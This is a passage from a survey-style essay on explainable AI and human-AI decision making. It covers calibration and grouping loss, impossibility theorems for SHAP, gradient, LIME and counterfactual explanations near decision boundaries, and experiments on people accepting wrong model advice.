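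A decision maker can come across errors without being able to recognise them. Suppose that 0.52 is the true probability for each of the 100 applicants, given everything in their files. Then nothing in the files separates the 48 who will repay from the 52 who will not. Reversing all 100 flags would produce 52 errors, and reversing half of them at random would produce about 50, so the best policy is to keep every flag and accept 48 errors. These errors are unavoidable with the available information, and no explanation computed from the files can reveal them, however complete it is. If 0.95 is likewise the true probability for each of the other 900, their 45 errors are unavoidable too.

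A person can do better than the model on such cases only by using information that the model lacks or uses badly. An explanation may help them notice that the model has misused an input, but it cannot supply a fact missing from the file.

### Errors hidden inside a calibrated score

Calibration describes an average, so it doesn't guarantee that 0.52 is the true probability for each applicant. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates this with a group of people to whom a calibrated model gives a 0.6 probability of cancer. Overall, 60% of them have cancer, but the group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The score would then be wrong for every individual, even though it matches the group's average.

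Grouping loss is the error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. A model's expected error is the sum of this loss, the loss from poor calibration, and an irreducible loss that even the best model with the same inputs would have.

Suppose the 100 borderline applicants consist of 50 whose true probability of default is 0.92 and 50 whose true probability is 0.12. The average is still 0.52, and flagging everyone still produces 48 errors. Flagging only the riskier 50 would produce 10 errors (4 wrong flags and 6 missed defaults). So 38 of the 48 errors were avoidable, even though the model was calibrated. An explanation could help the loan officer avoid them if it showed the fact that separates the two subgroups and the officer understood its importance.

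Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that this hidden variation matters most near the threshold. Take a threshold of 0.5 and count both kinds of error equally. Let c be the calibrated score and g the variance of the true probabilities among cases with that score. Knowing the true probabilities would then raise the share of correct decisions by at most

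√( g + (c − 0.5)² ) − | c − 0.5 |

With a variance of 0.04 in the true probability, an explanation can prevent at most about 18 errors per 100 cases at a score of 0.52, but only about 4 per 100 at a score of 0.95. When the score is far from the threshold, most of the variation leaves the true probability on the same side, so the right decision doesn't change.

Confident cases can hold more avoidable errors in total, despite their lower rate, if there are enough of them. At about 4 per 100, the 900 confident cases could hold up to 38 avoidable errors, compared with 18 among the borderline cases. Reaching 38 would require close to the greatest variance possible at a score of 0.95, and someone would have to check nine times as many files to find those errors. The bound therefore supports checking the borderline cases first, but it doesn't guarantee that most avoidable errors are there.

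The amount of hidden variation in real models depends on the kind of data people use them on. In the 2022 study, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux found substantial grouping loss in most of the 15 image classifiers they tested on unusual images such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. A text classifier showed the same pattern on topics it had not been trained on. Calibrating the scores did not remove the grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same distinction between calibration and grouping loss to the confidence that language models express in their answers. These results suggest that an attentive user has more avoidable errors to find when a model is used on unfamiliar cases.

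### What the person knows and the model does not

A person may have private information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome but are not among the model's inputs. Comparing their accuracy with the model's does not show whether they have any, because someone can have private information and still make worse predictions overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for private information and applies it to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals' emergency departments.

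Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin level. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return after being sent home. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients and made the correct decision for 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would arguably have been better. That rule would have been correct for 60% of the patients and would have admitted 98% of those who needed it, compared with 99% for the doctors.

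The test compares pairs of patients who have identical values for all nine inputs and therefore the same score. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors admitted only one of the two patients and only one turned out to need admission. They admitted the right one in 42 of the 44. Doctors with no information beyond the nine inputs would have been right in about 22. The doctors in the test might have considered, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which is not one of the inputs and may not be in the medical record.

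The result shows that the doctors knew something beyond the nine inputs, but a model with more inputs might capture some of it. Admission may also have led to some of the treatment that counted as evidence of need. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change how students do. It treats a link between the advisers' choices and later outcomes as necessary but not sufficient to show that they direct help expertly.

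### Measuring complementary information

The rational benchmark also gives a way to measure how much one source adds to another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the complementary value of a signal V, given a person's decisions D, as

R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

The value of V is how much an ideal agent who already knows the person's decisions could improve by also learning V. If the value is low, either V is not useful for the decision or the person has already used the information in it. Swapping the roles of person and model gives the value that the person's decisions add to the model's predictions. A related measure does the same for a single case.

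On chest X-rays, the measure showed that each of five models added information to radiologists' written reports, and vice versa. By the same measure, in an experiment on spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information in the data, and the decisions of people working alone contained about 15%. People who saw the predictions could have copied them, but their decisions contained only about 30%. Guo, Hartline and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the same experiment identified a flickering face as the clue that people neglected most and the AI used best, and an explanation could usefully point to a clue like that.

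Guo, Wu and colleagues tested this idea with 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses after seeing a model's estimates. Two models had nearly the same average error, about 14%. One also used two features that the researchers had relabelled so that people could not interpret them, which gave it more to add to people's guesses. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model.

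The type of explanation made a larger difference. For the model with more to add, highlighting the features that contributed information people lacked reduced errors by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary SHAP values and 6.0 for no explanation. For the other model, the same highlighting reduced errors by only 5.3 points, less than that model's average, so highlighting what a model contributes may not help when it contributes little. The researchers also built the complementary information into the task, and a real workplace may offer less of it.

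### Combining two uncertain opinions

According to *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), when a person and a model disagree, it is rational to follow whichever is more confident, but doing so can backfire. In one of its experiments, helping people judge their own confidence more accurately reduced errors when the model's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but increased them when the model was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, as even a calibrated model sometimes is.

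The model's confidence may also combine poorly with the person's. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that for some data, a rational person can never make the best decisions from calibrated confidence values. This problem disappears if the values are also aligned with the person's own confidence, which roughly means that an outcome does not become less likely when both the person and the model consider it more likely. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that perfect alignment makes the best way of deciding easier to learn.

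Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a more general limit. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of a person and a model into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. Calibration does not prevent this because it concerns only the average over all cases with a given score. A model may be right on 70% of the cases it scores 0.7 but on a much smaller share of those where the person disagrees.

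The theorem allows one kind of collaboration, in which one party corrects only the other's "obvious" errors. An error can be obvious to the person even when the model's score is close to the threshold. For example, a payslip that contradicts the typed income makes the error obvious if the loan officer has a reason to look at it.

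## What mathematics shows about explanations near the decision boundary

A loan officer who finds a mistyped income needs to know whether the model would have approved the applicant with the correct figure. The explanation on the screen describes only the case as entered, but people tend to extend explanations to slightly different cases anyway. If a list of factors puts sodium first, a doctor will probably assume that less sodium would mean a lower risk score. That assumption is safe for linear models, but several theorems show that it often isn't for the complex models that most need explaining.

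### SHAP, gradients and LIME

Suppose a made-up model has two inputs, a patient's cholesterol and sodium intake, each measured as a multiple of the average patient's. The model multiplies them to get a score and flags any patient who scores 6 or more. Patient A has cholesterol of 2.6 and sodium of 2.4, so the score is 6.24 and the margin above the threshold is 0.24.

SHAP starts with the score of a reference case, swaps in the patient's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Each change can depend on the order of the swaps, so SHAP averages over every possible order. It normally uses many background cases, but this example uses a single average patient, whose two inputs and score all equal 1, to simplify the arithmetic.

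| Order | Cholesterol adds | Sodium adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol first | 2.60 − 1.00 = 1.60 | 6.24 − 2.60 = 3.64 |
| Sodium first | 6.24 − 2.40 = 3.84 | 2.40 − 1.00 = 1.40 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 2.72 | 2.52 |

The two values add up to 5.24, the gap between the patient's score and the reference score. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

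Here J runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(J) is the average score when the features in J take the patient's values and the rest come from background cases. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. With two features, this fraction is always ½.

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For patient A, an extra 0.1 of cholesterol adds 0.24 to the score and an extra 0.1 of sodium adds 0.26, so the gradient is 2.4 for cholesterol and 2.6 for sodium. The gradient therefore ranks sodium first, whereas SHAP ranks cholesterol first. Both rankings are correct, because SHAP accounts for the distance between this patient and the average one, while the gradient describes small changes from the patient's current values.

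This difference matters near the threshold. If the sodium reading is 0.1 too high, the correct score is 2.6 × 2.3 = 5.98, and the model should not have flagged the patient. If the cholesterol reading is 0.1 too high instead, the correct score is 2.5 × 2.4 = 6.00, and the patient should still be flagged. A doctor with time to recheck only the top SHAP factor would check cholesterol and miss a sodium error that changes the decision.

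LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For patient A they would be about 2.4 and 2.6, like the gradient, because the score is almost linear over short distances. Where the score bends sharply within the sampled neighbourhood, the linear model fits only approximately, and its coefficients depend on how widely LIME samples.

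### Two similar patients with different reasons

Patient B has the same readings reversed, 2.4 for cholesterol and 2.6 for sodium. The score is again 6.24, with the same flag and margin, but the top factor changes from cholesterol to sodium if the screen uses SHAP, and from sodium to cholesterol if it uses the gradient.

The swap occurs because of the shape of the decision boundary. The boundary is the curve on which cholesterol times sodium equals 6, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient changes direction as the curve bends. This curve bends gently, so the two factors are nearly tied for both patients, and the patients would look different only on a screen that shows just the top factor. A sharper bend produces a real difference. If a model instead uses the larger of the two readings as its score and flags anyone above 2.5, patient A's score depends entirely on cholesterol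 and patient B's entirely on sodium.

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, start from a similar pair of patients and propose adding a warning to the explanation. Their method estimates how well the explanations of nearby cases predict the explanation of the case at hand. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that predicts an unknown value from known ones and is less certain when the known cases are less similar to the unknown one. Their new measure of similarity depends on both where the two cases lie and the shape of the boundary near them.

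The method samples points on the boundary and finds the shortest route between each pair that stays on the boundary. If the route has length d, the similarity of the two points is exp(−λd), where λ is a constant that Hill and colleagues usually set to 1. Two points one unit apart on a straight boundary then have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary curves so that the route between them is two units long, their similarity is 0.14. To compare two patients, the method averages over pairs of boundary points and gives most weight to the points nearest each patient. Hill and colleagues proved that if a boundary consists of flat pieces, bending one of them lowers the similarity of every pair of cases. Lower similarity means more uncertainty about the explanation. The final uncertainty estimate also includes random error from the explanation method itself, such as LIME's sampling error.

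Hill and colleagues tested the measure on an artificial boundary that oscillates faster and faster towards the centre. The measure correctly gave the highest uncertainty in the centre, while three existing methods that consider only the explainer's own error gave roughly the same figure everywhere. They then made real models simpler. Average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on German loan data and from 1.57 to 1.16 on census data, but barely changed on one set of small photographs. The existing methods' figures mostly stayed the same on tabular data, but on images of handwritten digits two of the three fell by about two thirds, as did the new measure. The case for the new measure is therefore strongest for tabular data, which most loan and risk models use.

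A high figure means that the explanation may not carry over to similar cases, not that the recommendation is wrong. A case can have a low figure and still lie close to the boundary, because a straight boundary gives stable explanations at any distance. The loan model with the mistyped income was linear, so the figure would not have singled out that applicant. A doctor or loan officer would also need to see the margin.

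### Whether attributions reveal the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, a person who uses an attribution to predict whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the score is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. A method belongs to this family if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average background score and if, when a model simply adds up separate contributions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a reference case to the actual one.

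Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a test with two possible answers, such as "rises" and "falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of answering correctly when the truth is one or the other, taken for the least favourable model of each kind. A coin toss scores 50% on both. Someone who always answers "rises" scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. The theorem states that no way of reading the attribution can beat this trade-off:

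sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The result rests on two assumptions. First, some background cases must lie outside the range of changes in question, which is nearly always true. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

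The proof relies on these methods' use of cases far from the patient. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the patient's score minus the background average. Two models that both give a patient a score of 6 and average 4 over the background will both produce a SHAP value of 2, even if one model's score rises with the feature near the patient and the other's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair always exists, because one can fix a model's behaviour near the patient and then adjust it far away until the attribution reaches any chosen number.

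This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether the attributions showed which direction of change would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing on images. The gradient is provably reliable for a small enough change, but the gradient alone doesn't show how small the change must be.

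Researchers draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials which concluded that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's survival result if the rule's Shapley value, the quantity SHAP computes, was close to zero. In general, a Shapley value close to zero does not imply that the rule had no effect.

A user who knows which change to ask about can simply run the model again. One extra run with the corrected income shows whether the mistake affected the recommendation. Looking for an unknown weakness takes far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a 5% change in ten features could move the output by more than 1% would take roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detection. Even that requires a known limit on how fast the score can change.

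### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

Some explanations are meant to offer recourse, which means helping people obtain a different outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can meet both of two reasonable demands. The first, recourse sensitivity, is that the explanation should point towards a change within the person's power that would lead to a satisfactory outcome, whenever such a change exists. The second, robustness, is that the explanation should be a continuous function of the inputs, so that a tiny difference between two people does not produce a large difference in their explanations.

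Their example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a transport card for the Dutch railways, which failed because a website kept rejecting his photograph. In their version, software accepts a photograph if the squared difference in brightness between the background and the face is large enough. Let x be the background's brightness minus the face's, and suppose that the software requires x² to be at least 100 and the user can change x by at most 10. A user at x = 1 can succeed only by brightening the background, because reaching −10 would require a change of 11, and for the same reason a user at x = −1 can succeed only by darkening it. A useful explanation must therefore be positive at 1 and negative at −1. If it changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though the user could succeed.

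The theorem needs only three mild assumptions. The benefit to the person must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Some change of output must be good enough where leaving it unchanged is not. The inputs must also include a straight line, longer than the distance the person can move, along which movement is possible. Under these assumptions, at least one continuous model causes the conflict. Not every model does, since a linear model avoids it because the useful direction is the same everywhere.

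The same conflict applies to counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the suggested case and the actual one is an attribution. One way to avoid it is to give more than one suggestion, such as "make the background either lighter or darker".

Bilodeau and colleagues describe this as a failure near the decision boundary, where the right direction of change should switch. "Near" has to mean within the person's reach. At x = 0 the photograph's score is as far below the threshold as it can be, but the advice must switch there because two parts of the boundary are equally close. Someone checking for mistakes should therefore not treat opposite advice for two similar cases as a sign of a model error, since both pieces of advice may be correct.

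### Explanations that rule nothing out

Perhaps an explanation could still reveal something about the model's behaviour on other cases, even if it cannot answer a particular question about them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November, give a minimum standard for this. Start with all the models that the user thinks possible. The model's score for a case rules out those that would have given it another score, which leaves a set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, which leaves a smaller set F_explain. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other cases,

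Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

where "F on S" means all the patterns of scores that the models in F can produce on the sample. Whereas Proposition 1 concerned what an explanation adds about the patient, this standard concerns what it adds about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
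| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule that holds for most cases it covers) | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by a search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

The proofs rely on changing a model only where no sampled cases fall. One can give a model any desired gradient at the patient's position by altering it in a tiny region around the patient, leaving its predictions on the sampled cases unchanged. SHAP depends on more of the model, but only on the overall average score and on cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can confine those cases to regions so thin that a random sample misses them. Günther and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to any finite number of explanations, so collecting a thousand of them does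 not solve the problem.

Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for very complex models. An anchor with no exceptions establishes the recommendation throughout a whole region. If a counterfactual is the closest case with a different recommendation, every nearer case has the same recommendation as the original. For patient A, the closest point on the boundary is about 0.07 away, so errors smaller than that cannot change the flag. A doctor with a borderline case would want to know this, but practical software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error and cannot guarantee that it has found the closest one.

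The standard is strict in that a model is ruled out only if the explanation makes it impossible, although a doctor may reasonably regard the strangest models as improbable. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities for future work. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation can meet it by restricting the model in a minute neighbourhood, or by restricting a tree that is still enormously complex. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 end points and a tree of depth 20 can have over a million, yet both count as limited.

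They suggest telling users how complex the model is. Even one fact about its complexity can help. If a score can change by at most L for each unit of distance, a case with margin m keeps its recommendation at every distance below m/L. Without that limit, the margin does not show how much input error would change the recommendation.

### Ranking correlated features

The reasons on the screen can also change when the lender retrains the model, even if the applicant's file stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of features by their importance to a model as a whole, usually measured by the average size of their SHAP values. They proved that if equally good models disagree about which of two correlated features matters more, no ranking can put every pair of features in order, stay the same from one retrained model to the next, and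 still agree with each model's own attributions.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose one model gives income more weight than the debt-to-income ratio, and another does the opposite. A ranking that places the same feature first for both models must contradict one of them. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The harder part is showing that models do disagree in this way. In simulations where two features had a correlation of 0.7, retraining reversed their importance ranking about half the time when their true effects were equal, and never when the effects differed by 0.2. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had some unstable rankings. The problem is therefore common, but it affects features of similar importance, and a dominant feature will usually still rank first.

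Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features cannot be separated. Averaging makes the ranking stable, but the result describes the typical model rather than the one that produced the recommendation. A regulator who wants to know what drives a lender's decisions in general may prefer the average, but an officer looking for a mistake in one recommendation needs the attributions of the model that made it. The theorem covers overall importance, though Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for individual cases are on average at least as unstable if the variation between models is roughly independent of the variation between cases.

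### Closeness and complexity

Only some of this mathematics is about the decision boundary. Hill and colleagues measure the boundary's shape directly. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem involves the boundary when the person wants a different recommendation, but it also covers other goals, such as raising a credit score by a set amount. Bilodeau and colleagues' result holds for any case, and Günther and colleagues' result for almost any, however large the margin. Caraker and colleagues' theorem does not refer to a boundary.

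The reliability of an attribution thus depends mainly on the complexity of the model, while closeness to the threshold determines how much harm an unreliable attribution can do. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that slightly lower sodium would reduce a patient's score. If the margin is large, the doctor is still right about what the model would recommend, but if it is small, the doctor is wrong about the recommendation too. The earlier margin condition also applies here, with a misread effect in place of a hidden factor. The doctor could not make this mistake with a linear model, because each input has the same effect everywhere, and the only danger would come from factors missing from the screen.

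### Rudin's objection and a reply from medicine

Before these theorems appeared, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that when lives or liberty are at stake, organisations should use models simple enough for people to read in full rather than rely on post-hoc explanations. Rudin's main argument concerns explanations that work as a simplified copy of the model. A copy that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler copy must differ from it somewhere. If the copy agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

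A copy that matches a model's output may still use different features to produce it. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A copy could reproduce its predictions fairly accurately by using race, and anyone who relied on the copy as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race.

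Part of Rudin's argument is stronger near the decision boundary. Suppose that a copy's score is always within 0.2 of the model's and that both use the same threshold. The two can then disagree only on cases where the model's score is less than 0.2 from the threshold. If a tenth of all cases are that close, a copy that agrees with the model 95% of the time overall could disagree with it on half of them. Someone with a borderline case therefore can't rely much on high overall agreement. But a user who knows the limit on the copy's error can tell when to be suspicious, which Rudin's argument seems to rule out. LIME, for one, does not provide such a limit.

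An explanation can be sound without being complete, as the three factors on the loan officer's screen were, so Rudin overstates the case in asserting that explanations "must be wrong". Exact SHAP values are also correct, though they may not be what the user wants to know. A poor explanation does not necessarily mean that the model is untrustworthy, since its developers can test its recommendations against actual outcomes.

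Rudin also makes a more practical point that applies to the mistyped income. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. If every input were equally likely to appear in an explanation, one that shows five of the 130 would include any particular mistake only about 4% of the time. A model with only five inputs would have fewer mistakes, and an explanation that shows five inputs would include all of them.

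Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not reflect how they reached their conclusions. They also cite experiments. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system highlighted the image regions that influenced its prediction than when it gave the prediction alone. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

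Wang and Yin's finding is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that covers every sufficiently varied set of models. People can still succeed with a particular model, just as gradients and LIME beat guessing on some of the tabular data. The defence is right that such successes count, and that a worst-case proof cannot settle how useful an explanation is in a clinic. But the proofs show that success with one model does not guarantee success with the next, so a hospital would have to test the explanations together with the model it intends to use.

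The comparison with colleagues is less convincing. A doctor who doubts a colleague's reasons can ask what the colleague would have concluded if the sodium reading had been lower. The doctor can't do this with a fixed list of factors, but could with software that allowed them to change an input and rerun the model. Hatherley and colleagues touch on the difficulty in a note about a manager who rejects a proposal, supposedly for lack of money, but really because it threatens the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but the manager would still refuse if the money were found. An employee who tries to find the money is wrong about what would change the decision, and a doctor who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation is misled in the same way about the model.

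Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can encourage overreliance, and they recommend combining such explanations with cognitive forcing and information about a system's reliability and known weaknesses. They do not separate borderline cases from clear ones. The gain of 4.7 points is an average over all the images, so it could have come largely from lesions that were easy to confirm once the system pointed them out.

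## Experiments with lay participants who receive wrong advice

The radiologists' average gain of 4.7 points from explanations could mean that they noticed more of the system's mistakes, or only that they followed it more often. To tell the two apart, researchers include wrong advice and count how often people accept it with and without an explanation. These comparisons require many participants, so researchers mostly recruit members of the public online and choose tasks that need little training.

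### A model no better than the people it advises

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that explanations had improved accuracy in earlier studies only where the model was much more accurate than the people. In one of these studies, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the model's help. The model alone reached 87%, so people would have done better by always following its advice.

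Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which a model and the average person were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The models were right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

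On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. This is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together did better than either alone. But people who also saw highlights supporting the model's answer were right 88% of the time, and no explanation in any of the three tasks significantly improved on showing only the answer and confidence.

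The small average change concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people found those reviews easy, and may have learned to rely on the model less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. They formed this hypothesis only after seeing the results. If it is right, the effect of an explanation depends on how hard the case is for the person.

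### Easy and difficult decisions

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model's answer appeared above the text, and about half the participants also saw LIME highlights of the words that counted most for and against that answer.

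The experiment centred on 14 biographies that the model had classified wrongly. Each participant classified nine of them alone and the other five with the model's advice, mixed with 14 biographies on which the model was right. Zhang and colleagues used the answers people gave alone to score how difficult each biography was:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which is at least 0.2 when there are five options. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The easiest biography scored 0.10, meaning 92% of people gave the same answer, and the hardest scored 0.66, meaning 47% did.

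People accepted wrong advice more often as difficulty rose, and the increase was steeper for those who saw highlights. In the fitted model, the odds of accepting wrong advice on the easiest biography were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. The odds were equal at a difficulty of about 0.5 and somewhat higher with highlights on the hardest biography. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use an explanation to check an answer only if they have a fairly clear answer of their own to compare it with.

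The evidence for this is only suggestive. The effect of highlights on acceptance of wrong advice changed with difficulty by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). The analysis used 14 biographies, many of middling difficulty. Even on easy biographies, people who saw highlights chose the wrong answer more often than people who had no advice. Zhang and colleagues analysed only cases where the model was wrong, so the highlights might also have made people reject more correct advice on easy cases. They also excluded biographies on which most people in a trial run made the same mistake as the model, and people are least likely to notice those errors.

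### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. In five experiments with 731 people in total, a simulated AI system recommended an exit from a maze, and its explanation highlighted a path. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without the explanation. In harder mazes, the explanation made them follow wrong advice less often.

Their theory is that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. In a large maze, following a path highlighted by the explanation takes much less effort than finding one, so checking becomes worthwhile. In many earlier experiments, explanations saved little effort. For example, when the task is to answer a question about a passage of text, reading the model's written explanation may take as long as reading the passage. Further experiments supported the theory.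 Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. Participants also placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on those for hard mazes.

A simplified version of this reasoning shows how the two results fit together. Ignoring the risk that a check leads someone to reject right advice, checking is worthwhile if

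q × k × v > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, k is the chance that a check would reveal the error, v is the value of correcting it, and c is the cost of the check. If a correct answer earns 10 cents, a fifth of the advice is wrong and a check reveals every error, then a check is worth 2 cents of effort. If it reveals only a quarter of the errors, it is worth half a cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied c and v in maze tasks, where k is close to 1 whatever the maze's size, because anyone who traces the path carefully will find out whether it works. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the biographies all took about the same effort to read, but k fell as the right answer became less clear. Explanations can therefore help with laborious tasks that have a clear answer but fail with quick, ambiguous ones.

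Advice on a borderline case is more likely to be wrong, so checking it is more worthwhile. But if the evidence is as balanced for the person as for the model, a check is unlikely to reveal the error, and making the explanation easier to read would do little good.

### Whether the person can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) proposed that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. They compared a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take a long time to find but is quick to check. A path through a maze and a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating where Einstein was born both meet this standard. Highlighted words in a film review do not, because a model may call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects even though the reviewer goes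 on to say that the film was terrible.

Verification can depend on the exact question. If a path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may work. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them is not enough to answer it, and the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

By this standard, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A person could still use an unfaithful explanation to confirm an answer, such as when a model finds the answer by one method and justifies it by another. The complete list of weights in a large linear model is faithful, but nobody could use it to do this.

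People who recognise an error may still not know the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and a model that is right 10% of the time but whose answers people can check perfectly. When the model is wrong, people have to solve the problem themselves, so someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with the model, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. A loan officer has an easier task in this respect because there are only two options, so rejecting a wrong flag gives the right decision.

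Fok and Weld support their rule with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in five of these allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three people did as well without the explanation. Such a perfect split is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and there was no separate test of whether participants could verify the answers.

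The experiments on difficulty support a looser version of the rule. The maze results fit it well and are among the five successes. The results for highlighted biographies fit it only if verification depends on the person as well as the explanation, because the same kind of highlighting seemed to help with easy biographies but not with hard ones. Fok and Weld allow for this by saying that verification is a matter of degree and varies with the person's knowledge.

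No one can fully verify decisions such as lending when they are made, because the outcome depends partly on future events, but a loan officer can still check inputs such as the income that was typed in.

### Similar cases and feature attributions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a small experiment which suggests that an explanation can also help people without letting them verify the answer. The 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either sorted biographies into the same five professions or judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with a model's advice while thinking aloud.

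The advice came with LIME attributions for half of the questions and with the two most similar cases from the training data for the other half. Each of these cases was shown with the model's answer and the true answer. The model was wrong on 6 of the 16 questions. The following numbers of correct answers are totals across the two tasks.

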